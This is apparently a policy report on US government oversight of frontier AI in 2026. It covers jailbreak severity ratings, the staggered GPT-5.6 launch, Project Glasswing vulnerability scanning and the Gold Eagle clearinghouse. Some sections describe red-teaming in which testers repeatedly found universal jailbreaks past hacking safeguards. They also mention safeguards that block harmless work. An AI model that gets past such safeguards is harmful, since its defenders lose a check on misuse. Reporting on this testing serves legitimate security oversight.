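Part of the problem in June was that the two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The table applies the scale's four criteria to what Anthropic and Moussouris reported about Amazon's technique.

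| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None, if weaker public models find the same flaws |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Limited: several flaws, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work turns it into an attack | Moderate: a simple request, then several manual steps |
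| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain it | High: an everyday request, and public since June 12 |

The four scores are normally added together, but a jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique that led to the shutdown would therefore get this lowest rating, although it was easy to find and fairly easy to use.

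The score therefore depends on the choice of comparison. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, if "fix this code" led Fable to a flaw that no other model could find, the capability gain would no longer be zero and the other three scores would count.

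Reviewers may raise the rating, for example when nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, but they may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from the top of the scale: a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that would have cleared its own product, and its partners also build or sell frontier models. Measuring against existing tools is still reasonable, because restricting one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The comparison can also be quick. Anthropic had made a first one by the evening of June 12, so CAISI could perhaps have made its own before Commerce acted. But the scale does not bind the government, and under the draft each government decides which level would justify an order.

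Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable's hacking safeguards, and promised that staff would watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anyone may take part without signing a confidentiality agreement, and may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Researchers may also tell other providers whose models have the same weakness. The programme does not pay researchers, and it does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

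### What Anthropic promised the government

When the controls ended on June 30, Anthropic published four commitments, which combined work it was already doing with new proposals:

- **Access before release.** Government partners will get expanded early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the evaluators during testing.
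- **Information about safeguards.** Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let it test the new safeguards built in response. It will also share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- **Joint research.** The company will set up teams to work on government priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
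- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other providers on a voluntary standard for security and testing, and contribute tests and tools that agencies can use across the industry.

The first commitment goes further than Anthropic's 2024 agreement, which gave government testers access to the company's major models. Testers will now also receive the safeguards and help from Anthropic's engineers. Amazon's report concerned a safeguard, so the change addresses the problem that caused the shutdown. Testers may still miss the next bypass, since government testers had already attacked Fable's safeguards before the June launch.

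The third commitment could be the largest burden on Anthropic, because engineers and computing power that it gives to government testing are not available for its own products. Anthropic gave no figures for either, so outsiders cannot check whether it keeps the promise. It also did not say whether the administration had asked for any of these commitments in return for lifting the controls.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to agree. The company, recently valued at $965 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry that the government could shut down its best product. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts, but thinks it probably had other reasons to appease the administration too.

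Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. He used the word "approve" even though the government's executive order, four weeks earlier, had disclaimed any licensing of models. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, called the affair an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

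An administration official told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. These warnings may bring more companies into testing, but they could also make companies less open with the testers. One lawyer asked in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) why a provider would cooperate if it believed the government's tests were inaccurate and might still lead to such drastic action.

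### What customers had to do

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products or internal tools lost access to it in one evening. Anthropic's other models still worked, but switching to them was not always simple. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to find every system that used either model, including systems run by their suppliers. A tool that automatically adopted the newest Claude model might have been using Fable 5 without anyone at the company choosing it.

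The firm said that before sending the work to another model, customers should check whether their contracts, data rules or industry regulations required a new review. It also advised them to record when access ended and which model they used instead.

Customers with foreign employees also needed to know who could have reached the models, directly or through another program. If Anthropic had found a way to exclude only foreigners, these companies would have had to divide their teams by nationality. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that a restriction like this could slow repairs and push people towards less visible workarounds.

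The shutdown cut off security teams' access to the software and delayed their work. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June, and many with access were using it to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems before attackers had comparable tools. The American organisations on Commerce's list got Mythos 5 back after two weeks. On June 30 a licence was no longer required, but Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its remaining partners in the United States and abroad could have it. In Britain, the member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it was switched off.

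When Fable 5 returned, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until July 7. After that, they needed separate credits. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until those services could restore it.

In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic describes the June order and warns that similar action could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also lists changes in the government's view of Anthropic or its technology among the risks of selling to public agencies.

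## The staggered release of GPT-5.6

In late June 2026, while Claude Fable 5 was still offline, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, before launch. Axios described this as the first such request to an American AI company. From June 26 to July 9, OpenAI offered the model only to customers whose names it had shared with the government.

### How the preview came about

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra roughly matches GPT-5.5 at half the price, and Luna is the cheapest. OpenAI had been showing the models to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met with the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company thought it might have to release the models in stages but did not expect to need officials' approval for each customer.

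The request came from ONCD and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Altman told staff about the limited preview on June 24. After OpenAI had shared this plan with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. A source gave Axios a milder account of what was probably the same conversation, saying Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

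The preview opened to about 20 companies. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI planned to add customers the following week, including some abroad, and was expanding the preview globally when it announced the July 9 release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

The government's approach had changed at least as much as the models had, although Axios' source denied that the administration had suddenly become stricter and pointed to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. AISI's tests support that comparison. Sol completed the simulated corporate attack "The Last Ones" in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 for the newer version of Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 had also matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests, and OpenAI had put it on general sale in April without any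 such restriction. Irregular found Sol level with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. The limits also covered Luna, which scored below GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's own hacking puzzles.

### A voluntary step or approval of each customer

OpenAI presented the arrangement as cooperation. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as though OpenAI was notifying the government. According to The Information, however, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In a third account, reported in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives told reporters that the company sent the government a list and got feedback on it, but they could not explain how the White House approved customers.

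Altman's memo is probably the most reliable of these descriptions, because he wrote it to tell employees how the preview would work, whereas the company had to avoid offending officials in its public post. Government feedback on a customer list also amounts to approval if the company will not add a customer against that advice. It is unclear whether officials rejected any customers, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the process was.

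The White House denied having approved anything, and an official told Axios that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This is correct as a statement of law. But Lutnick's department had cut off Anthropic's models less than two weeks before he called Altman, so OpenAI had good reason to treat his warning as more than advice. OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from the government's leadership, as Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

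### Attacks on the safeguards

OpenAI used its own models to attack its safeguards automatically and search for universal jailbreaks. This took the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or 1,000 chips running for 29 days. The work did not depend on the delay, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) already gave the same figure on June 26.

The company tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, the benchmark of known software flaws. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10 per cent of tasks before repairs and none afterwards. This result is little evidence of how well the repairs work against other attacks.

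Human testers from four private companies also attacked the safeguards. They began on June 3 and continued for more than a month, overlapping with the preview. OpenAI let them see how its classifiers labelled each request and read the reasoning of the AI system that reviews suspicious conversations, neither of which an ordinary attacker would see. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of general release, says the company dealt with all the testers' findings before launch.

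AISI had similar access and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some let it carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

AISI's results make the zero per cent figure much less reassuring. Skilled people kept finding ways past safeguards that OpenAI had already attacked on a huge scale, although a criminal without AISI's inside knowledge would probably take longer to find them.

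The government may have treated the two companies inconsistently. According to Anthropic, testers including AISI had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its launch, yet the Commerce Department restricted that model over a much narrower bypass. GPT-5.6 went on general sale even though AISI had repeatedly broken its safeguards. Officials have not explained the difference. One plausible reason is that OpenAI changed its product when testers reported problems, whereas the administration's main complaint about Anthropic was that the company had refused to act.

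### What "Critical" means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles dangerous abilities. A model has "High" hacking ability if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws and develop working exploits of every severity for many well-protected, critical systems, without human help
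- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models "High" but not "Critical". To rule out "Critical", it had Sol search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including the browsers Chromium and Firefox. Sol could work for days and follow many leads at once. A crash counted only as a lead, and Sol had to produce reproducible evidence that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

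Sol found real bugs and built parts of exploits, such as ways to read or alter memory that should have been inaccessible. It gained this kind of control through a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program. But it never combined the parts into a complete working attack. OpenAI thinks Sol's main weakness was judgement, especially in deciding which leads to pursue further and how to turn a crash into control.

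A model that still needs an expert to make those decisions stays below "Critical", even if it could save that expert a lot of time. OpenAI also warned that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used". "Critical" is the company's own category, and in June the government had not yet set the classified threshold that the executive order called for. OpenAI's finding therefore could not show whether GPT-5.6 would count as a covered frontier model.

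The finding was reassuring only briefly, because GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical" within eight weeks. OpenAI still released that model, so the rating does not bar release.

### What cleared the launch

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 for the government, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions, a source told Axios. The fullest public account of the testing comes from Altman's interview with CNBC (2026). He said that when officials found a problem, OpenAI either fixed it or argued that the behaviour was desirable. He said the company made "many changes" but gave no example, and he called the government's technical ability "impressive".

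Stricter blocking of potentially harmful hacking activity may have been one of the changes Altman meant. OpenAI's June system card opens with the five most important things to know about the models. The July card adds a sixth, in which OpenAI says that it is taking "a more conservative approach" and that Sol's hacking safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI, AISI or its own staff prompted the stricter blocking.

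CAISI's results for GPT-5.6 are not public. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had included a short summary of CAISI's findings. In the GPT-5.6 card, the chapters on hacking and safeguards include results from AISI and private testers but none from CAISI. Earlier in June, officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. Outsiders therefore do not know which tests the model had to pass, or whether there was a pass mark. When the preview began, OpenAI said officials supported a wider launch unless further testing raised concerns. The simplest explanation for the general release is that no remaining concern was serious enough to stop it.

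### Whether this was licensing

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports both criticisms. The table compares the preview with a typical licensing scheme.

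| Feature | Normal licensing scheme | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A law that requires permission | A request, under an order that disclaims licensing |
| Criteria | Published in advance | None published, for the model or for its customers |
| Deadline | A set period for the decision | None announced; Altman hoped for "a couple of weeks" |
| Decision | Written, usually with reasons | Feedback on lists, then a reported green light that the White House denied giving |
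| Appeal | To a higher official or a court | No known procedure |

The preview had the main effect of a licence, because a business could not use GPT-5.6 until officials had seen its name, but it had almost none of a licence's protections. A company that agrees to a request has no formal decision to challenge, and a customer left off the list may never learn why. Critics told Fortune that such a system lets the government discriminate between companies. There is no evidence that it did so here, but the process would have made favouritism hard to detect.

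Some critics of the method accept the need for control. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, about the Fable case, argued that licensing might be necessary but should not be imposed without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds.

OpenAI defended the arrangement mainly on practical grounds. Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, and what followed largely supported this. He had hoped for general release a couple of weeks after the preview began, and it came after 13 days. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public first, and the model was then unavailable for more than two weeks.

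This defence explains why OpenAI agreed, but it does not answer the critics. If cooperation was the quickest route because refusal might have brought an order like the one Anthropic received, OpenAI was responding partly to a threat. "Informal licensing" is therefore a fair description of the preview, even though it lasted less than two weeks and no official formally ordered it.

In July Altman said government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair, quick". The GPT-5.6 review was fairly quick, but outsiders could not understand how it worked, and without criteria or reasons they cannot judge whether it was fair.

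### What the delay cost

OpenAI has not published an estimate of lost sales. GPT-5.6 was the company's newest generally available model for 56 days before GPT-6 Astra replaced it. If OpenAI had released it to everyone on June 26, that period would have lasted 69 days, so the preview took up about 19 per cent of the time. The government probably did not cause all of this delay, because OpenAI had already thought it might need to stagger the release.

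OpenAI also lost time against its competitors. Fable 5 returned to the market on July 1, eight days before GPT-5.6 became generally available, and Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as OpenAI.

Customers lost the chance to save money. If Terra could do GPT-5.5's work with the same number of tokens, a business spending $10,000 a day on GPT-5.5 would have overpaid by about $65,000 over the 13 days. Some early testers lost a tool they had come to rely on. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote that when his company lost access, "I quickly started to go insane without it", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI said the restrictions also kept its best tools from people defending computer systems.

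OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter safeguards can interfere with harmless work even after the launch. It lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

Investors worried more about future releases than about these 13 days. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" because investors might value AI companies less if the government could delay their best products. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Axios also reported a surge in the use of Chinese open-source models, but linked it to customers' efforts to cut costs, so it doesn't show that the restrictions drove customers away.

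Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute predicted that unexplained use of export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*. OpenAI released a much stronger model only eight weeks later, so his prediction does not seem to have come true for that company.

OpenAI may also have benefited from the arrangement. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* points out that if a model causes harm after a release the government took part in, it is harder to blame only the company.

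## Who gets early access besides the government

Anthropic restricted access to a powerful model more than two months before officials asked OpenAI to do the same. On April 7, 2026, it began Project Glasswing, in which organisations that build or maintain important software use Claude Mythos Preview to search that software for flaws. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was worried the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

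### The partners and what they could use

Anthropic named 11 launch partners. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft run large cloud services. Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia make devices, chips and network equipment, while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. JPMorganChase was the only bank, and the Linux Foundation supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations also got access.

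Partners could scan their own code and open-source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, and stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens generated. The company also gave $4 million to open-source organisations.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists power, water, health care, communications and hardware among the industries that the first group had not covered well. A successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting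 the model.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers security teams the company's most capable models with classifiers that block less. Since October 6, teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Glasswing members are moving to a level called Specialized Access.

### Why defenders wanted a head start

Both defenders and attackers can use a model that finds security flaws. If defenders get it some months earlier, they can fix the flaws before attackers can use it to find them. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

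The lead over other closed models was much shorter than that, because GPT-5.5 went on general sale, with safeguards, in late April. Attackers who wanted an equally capable model without effective safeguards had to wait for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that AISI found in December to be level with Mythos 5. Defenders therefore had eight months at most.

After a flaw is found, somebody must confirm it, the software's maintainers must write a patch (a repair), and users must install it. By convention, finders keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Attackers may exploit the flaw before a patch exists. In March the security company Mandiant said that patches came on average seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*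 (2026).

The early access period can therefore end with many known flaws still unpatched. Anthropic acknowledges that the period when AI finds flaws quickly but people patch them slowly "presents new risks".

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By May 22, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found using Claude Opus 4.6 on an earlier version.

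Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows what happened to the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical.

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
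| Patched | 75 |

Some maintainers asked for findings that no person had checked, so the 530 reports include flaws rated only by the model. The model rarely reported a flaw that did not exist, but it often overstated severity. People who checked its findings agreed with its rating in only 62 per cent of cases. Anthropic does not explain how its partners graded their 10,000 flaws. If they relied on the model's ratings, and those were wrong equally often for their code, the number of flaws that deserved their rating would be nearer 6,000.

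Maintainers had patched only 75 of the reported flaws, or 14 per cent. Anthropic expected to confirm nearly 3,900 severe flaws from the scan. Even if maintainers had made all 75 repairs in the six weeks after launch, fixing the rest at that pace would take about six years. The pace was likely to rise, because most reports were still within the 90-day window. But several maintainers said they were short of people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A June summary of Anthropic's project by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counted 1,596 flaws disclosed to maintainers and 97 fixed.

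Companies that own their code can patch it faster than open-source projects can. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells to businesses, used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says open-source projects are slower largely because they rely on volunteers, who also have to coordinate each disclosure.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's own figures support his point about patches. His claim about other models was fairer in late May than it would have been in early April, before GPT-5.5 came out.

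Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but it was slow to update its public record. The security company VulnCheck searched the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in April and found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which mentioned Glasswing. This was about a week after the launch, when most findings were still confidential, so the count is weak evidence that the project had achieved little. The later delay is harder to excuse. Garrity (2026) notes that Anthropic published a ledger of its disclosures on May 22 and did not update it until the project was almost five months old. Outsiders therefore could not use it to follow the repairs over the summer, when many of the 90-day windows closed.

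### How the government entered the choice

Anthropic chose the first partners itself, but it said the June expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with partners, maintainers and the US government. It did not explain how the two sides had settled the White House's earlier objection to a smaller expansion.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic announced the expansion. Section 3(b)(iii) provides for developers to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for covered frontier models. The Federal Register text gives the purposes of early access as promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It contains no criteria for choosing partners, no limit on their number, and no procedure for disagreements between the developer and the government. Because the framework is voluntary, a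 developer could in theory still choose its partners alone.

In practice, Anthropic soon needed government permission to give its partners access. After the shutdown, the Commerce Department's letter of June 26 restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The letter was based on export law rather than section 3(b)(iii), but it used the same term, "trusted partners". Access now depended on nationality as well as the importance of an organisation's code, and foreign partners that had met Anthropic's conditions had to wait. In response, Anthropic called for "a durable, transparent process" that would give defenders certainty about access.

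A less noticed part of the order, Section 2(c)(iii), directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Few of them would qualify under Anthropic's approach, because an attack on one of them would rarely affect 100 million people. They benefit from Glasswing mainly when their suppliers fix the software they run. Direct access might help them less than it would help a software company, since they usually cannot change software written by others.

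### The Treasury's clearinghouse

Small operators mostly need to know which patches to install first. Section 2(d) of the order was partly meant to help with this. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, and with voluntary help from AI companies and infrastructure operators. The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, 12 days after the deadline, on July 14.

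The Treasury was an unusual choice to lead work on software flaws. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved in AI policy partly because banks had warned that advanced models could cause an outage that would stop them from sending money. Large banks were also among the first users of Mythos.

The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning so that two organisations do not spend money searching the same code for the same flaws. It then confirms that reported flaws are real and removes duplicates. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws to fix first and help to fix them. Finally, the clearinghouse distributes patches to the organisations that need them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026)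 notes that Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything.

Reports enter through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software sorts and ranks them, then passes them to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which has long coordinated between people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them. At the launch, officials said the clearinghouse was already receiving and confirming flaws and would use closed models such as Mythos to look for more. They were still building a way to share flaws with the affected organisations without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

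In August, CISA described Gold Eagle more modestly, as software for receiving, confirming and deduplicating reports of vulnerabilities that people find with AI. That handles one of the four tasks well but barely covers the others. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reported that CISA also said Gold Eagle would supplement rather than replace private efforts.

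CISA then changed platforms, planning to open VINCE-NT, a more automated successor, on September 17. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, all reports to CISA must go through VINCE-NT after November 17. The old portal remains open for reports to the Carnegie Mellon team. The notice does not explain how the split affects Gold Eagle, which CISA had built around the old platform.

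The White House's launch statement does not include the number of flaws confirmed or patches distributed. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the government should record a baseline "or nobody will ever know if this helped". By late 2026 there was good evidence that the clearinghouse could take in reports, but no public measurement of whether it had sped up repairs.

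### Doubts about the clearinghouse

Moussouris thinks Gold Eagle could be useful if it confirms findings before they reach overworked maintainers. She doubts it can coordinate scanning, because researchers around the world will keep searching whatever they like and reporting directly to maintainers. Getting government agencies to stop duplicating each other's scans would be more realistic. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, considers the concern about false reports "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Over 90 per cent of the open-source flaws that people checked were real, which supports his view.

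Staffing is a more serious problem. According to Moussouris, the CERT Coordination Center lacks the funding for enough analysts to handle a programme of this size, and reports could wait weeks or months. The clearinghouse could then cause the same kind of delay that Anthropic found among open-source maintainers.

Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI security company Corridor, would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had assigned this work before the Trump administration cut its staff. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) rejects a state-run clearinghouse altogether, citing Glasswing as evidence that companies can organise disclosure themselves under shared norms. Glasswing is a good argument for letting companies search for flaws but a weaker one for leaving the rest of the work to them, because one company decided who could take part, and by May most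 of the severe flaws it had reported in open-source code remained unpatched.

A database of unpatched flaws, which Moussouris calls a "bug jackpot", would also be valuable to criminals and foreign governments. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reported that on December 1, members of Congress questioned bank regulators about their defences after a breach of a Treasury system. Whether or not that breach affected Gold Eagle, it gives companies reason to worry about the Treasury's own security when deciding what to share.

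The clearinghouse also depends on a law that may lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some legal claims when they share threat information. A senior official told reporters in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. The law was due to expire in September, but a stopgap measure keeps its protections until December 11. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend them to 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

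### Measured effects on companies

Most of the measured effects come from companies in Glasswing, and Anthropic chose which results to publish. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and Microsoft expected its patch releases to keep growing for some time.

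These numbers show an increase in repairs, but they don't measure whether the head start reduced successful attacks, which is its purpose. More patches also mean more work for customers, who have to test and install them. The closest example of a prevented loss comes from a partner bank, where Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but that involved detecting fraud rather than finding software flaws.

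Amazon, Google and Microsoft also gained a product to sell, because partners could use Mythos Preview through their cloud services. Six security research firms outside the group got work checking the model's findings in open-source software. Power and water companies joined only in June, after Anthropic had published its results.

In response, IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, the Linux Foundation created Akrites, and Chainguard created Athena, all to coordinate repairs. A company that finds a flaw now has more places to report it, but no agreed order for doing so. Lorenc hopes these schemes and Gold Eagle will work together, with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

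### What lawyers and smaller developers expect

Other effects are still predictions. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by sending its vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle. Shane Barney, the security chief of Keeper Security, expects companies to hesitate most to share flaws that have no fix yet. Early coordination would help most with those flaws, so the fear could do damage even if no bank is ever sued.

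A bank that stays out of programmes like Gold Eagle might face questions too. The law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes recommendations from New York's financial regulator that companies consider whether they need faster ways to find and fix flaws. Wiley interprets this advice as a sign that the regulator recognises the value of such programmes, but the regulator has not proposed one of its own, and the advice does not require companies to join one.

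Nolan reports that smaller AI developers who did not see the August framework fear it will entrench the largest companies' closed models. The unpublished list of trusted partners could have the same effect. Companies on the list could benefit as customers, and the developers whose models they test could establish themselves early in banks and utilities, where newcomers would find it hard to displace them. Nobody has published sales figures that would show whether this has happened. Smaller developers have one advantage if they release open-weight models, which need no partner list.

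### Whether to publish the criteria

In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu recommends that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish the qualifications for a trusted partner. The criteria would be "function-based", which suggests that an organisation would qualify by the work it does, such as running a power grid or maintaining widely used code. Liu argues that without criteria, nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible.

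Published criteria would let an organisation that was left out, such as a regional water company, see whether it needed better security or whether its systems were not important enough. Investors and rivals could also check whether the largest technology companies were getting preferential treatment. This matters for Glasswing because Amazon, one of its launch partners, had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. There is no evidence that the investment influenced Amazon's selection, and Amazon's importance to the internet is enough to explain it, but published criteria would make that easier to show.

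There are also good reasons for discretion. In April, Anthropic had to act before rivals caught up, and writing and consulting on a standard could have taken much of that time. Officials may have secret intelligence that a foreign government is preparing to attack a particular industry, and could not explain a decision based on it. Applicants might tailor their paperwork to fixed rules without improving their security. Publishing the partners' names could show attackers where to look for access to the model.

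Most of these objections concern individual decisions or names, so they do not justify keeping the general criteria secret. NIST could publish minimum requirements and let officials make urgent or classified exceptions, with a record that cleared reviewers could inspect. Anthropic had already given its main reasons for selecting partners without revealing any partner's weaknesses, although it did not publish a full standard that applicants could use. At the launch, it also suggested that an independent body with members from government and industry might eventually be best placed to do such work. Neither the company that sells the model nor the agencies that want to use it would then choose the partners.

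## Use by the military and intelligence agencies

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025. Within a year the two sides were in dispute over who decides what a model may do once the military depends on it. The department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. In June 2026 President Trump told agencies to make sure no company could unilaterally switch off or change a military AI system.

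### The two uses Anthropic refused to allow

Anthropic supplied Claude under a policy for government customers that restricted mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In such warfare, a weapon system running Claude could in principle identify a target, decide that it met the conditions for an attack and launch the strike without human involvement. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic said in a court filing that it agreed to drop every restriction except the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

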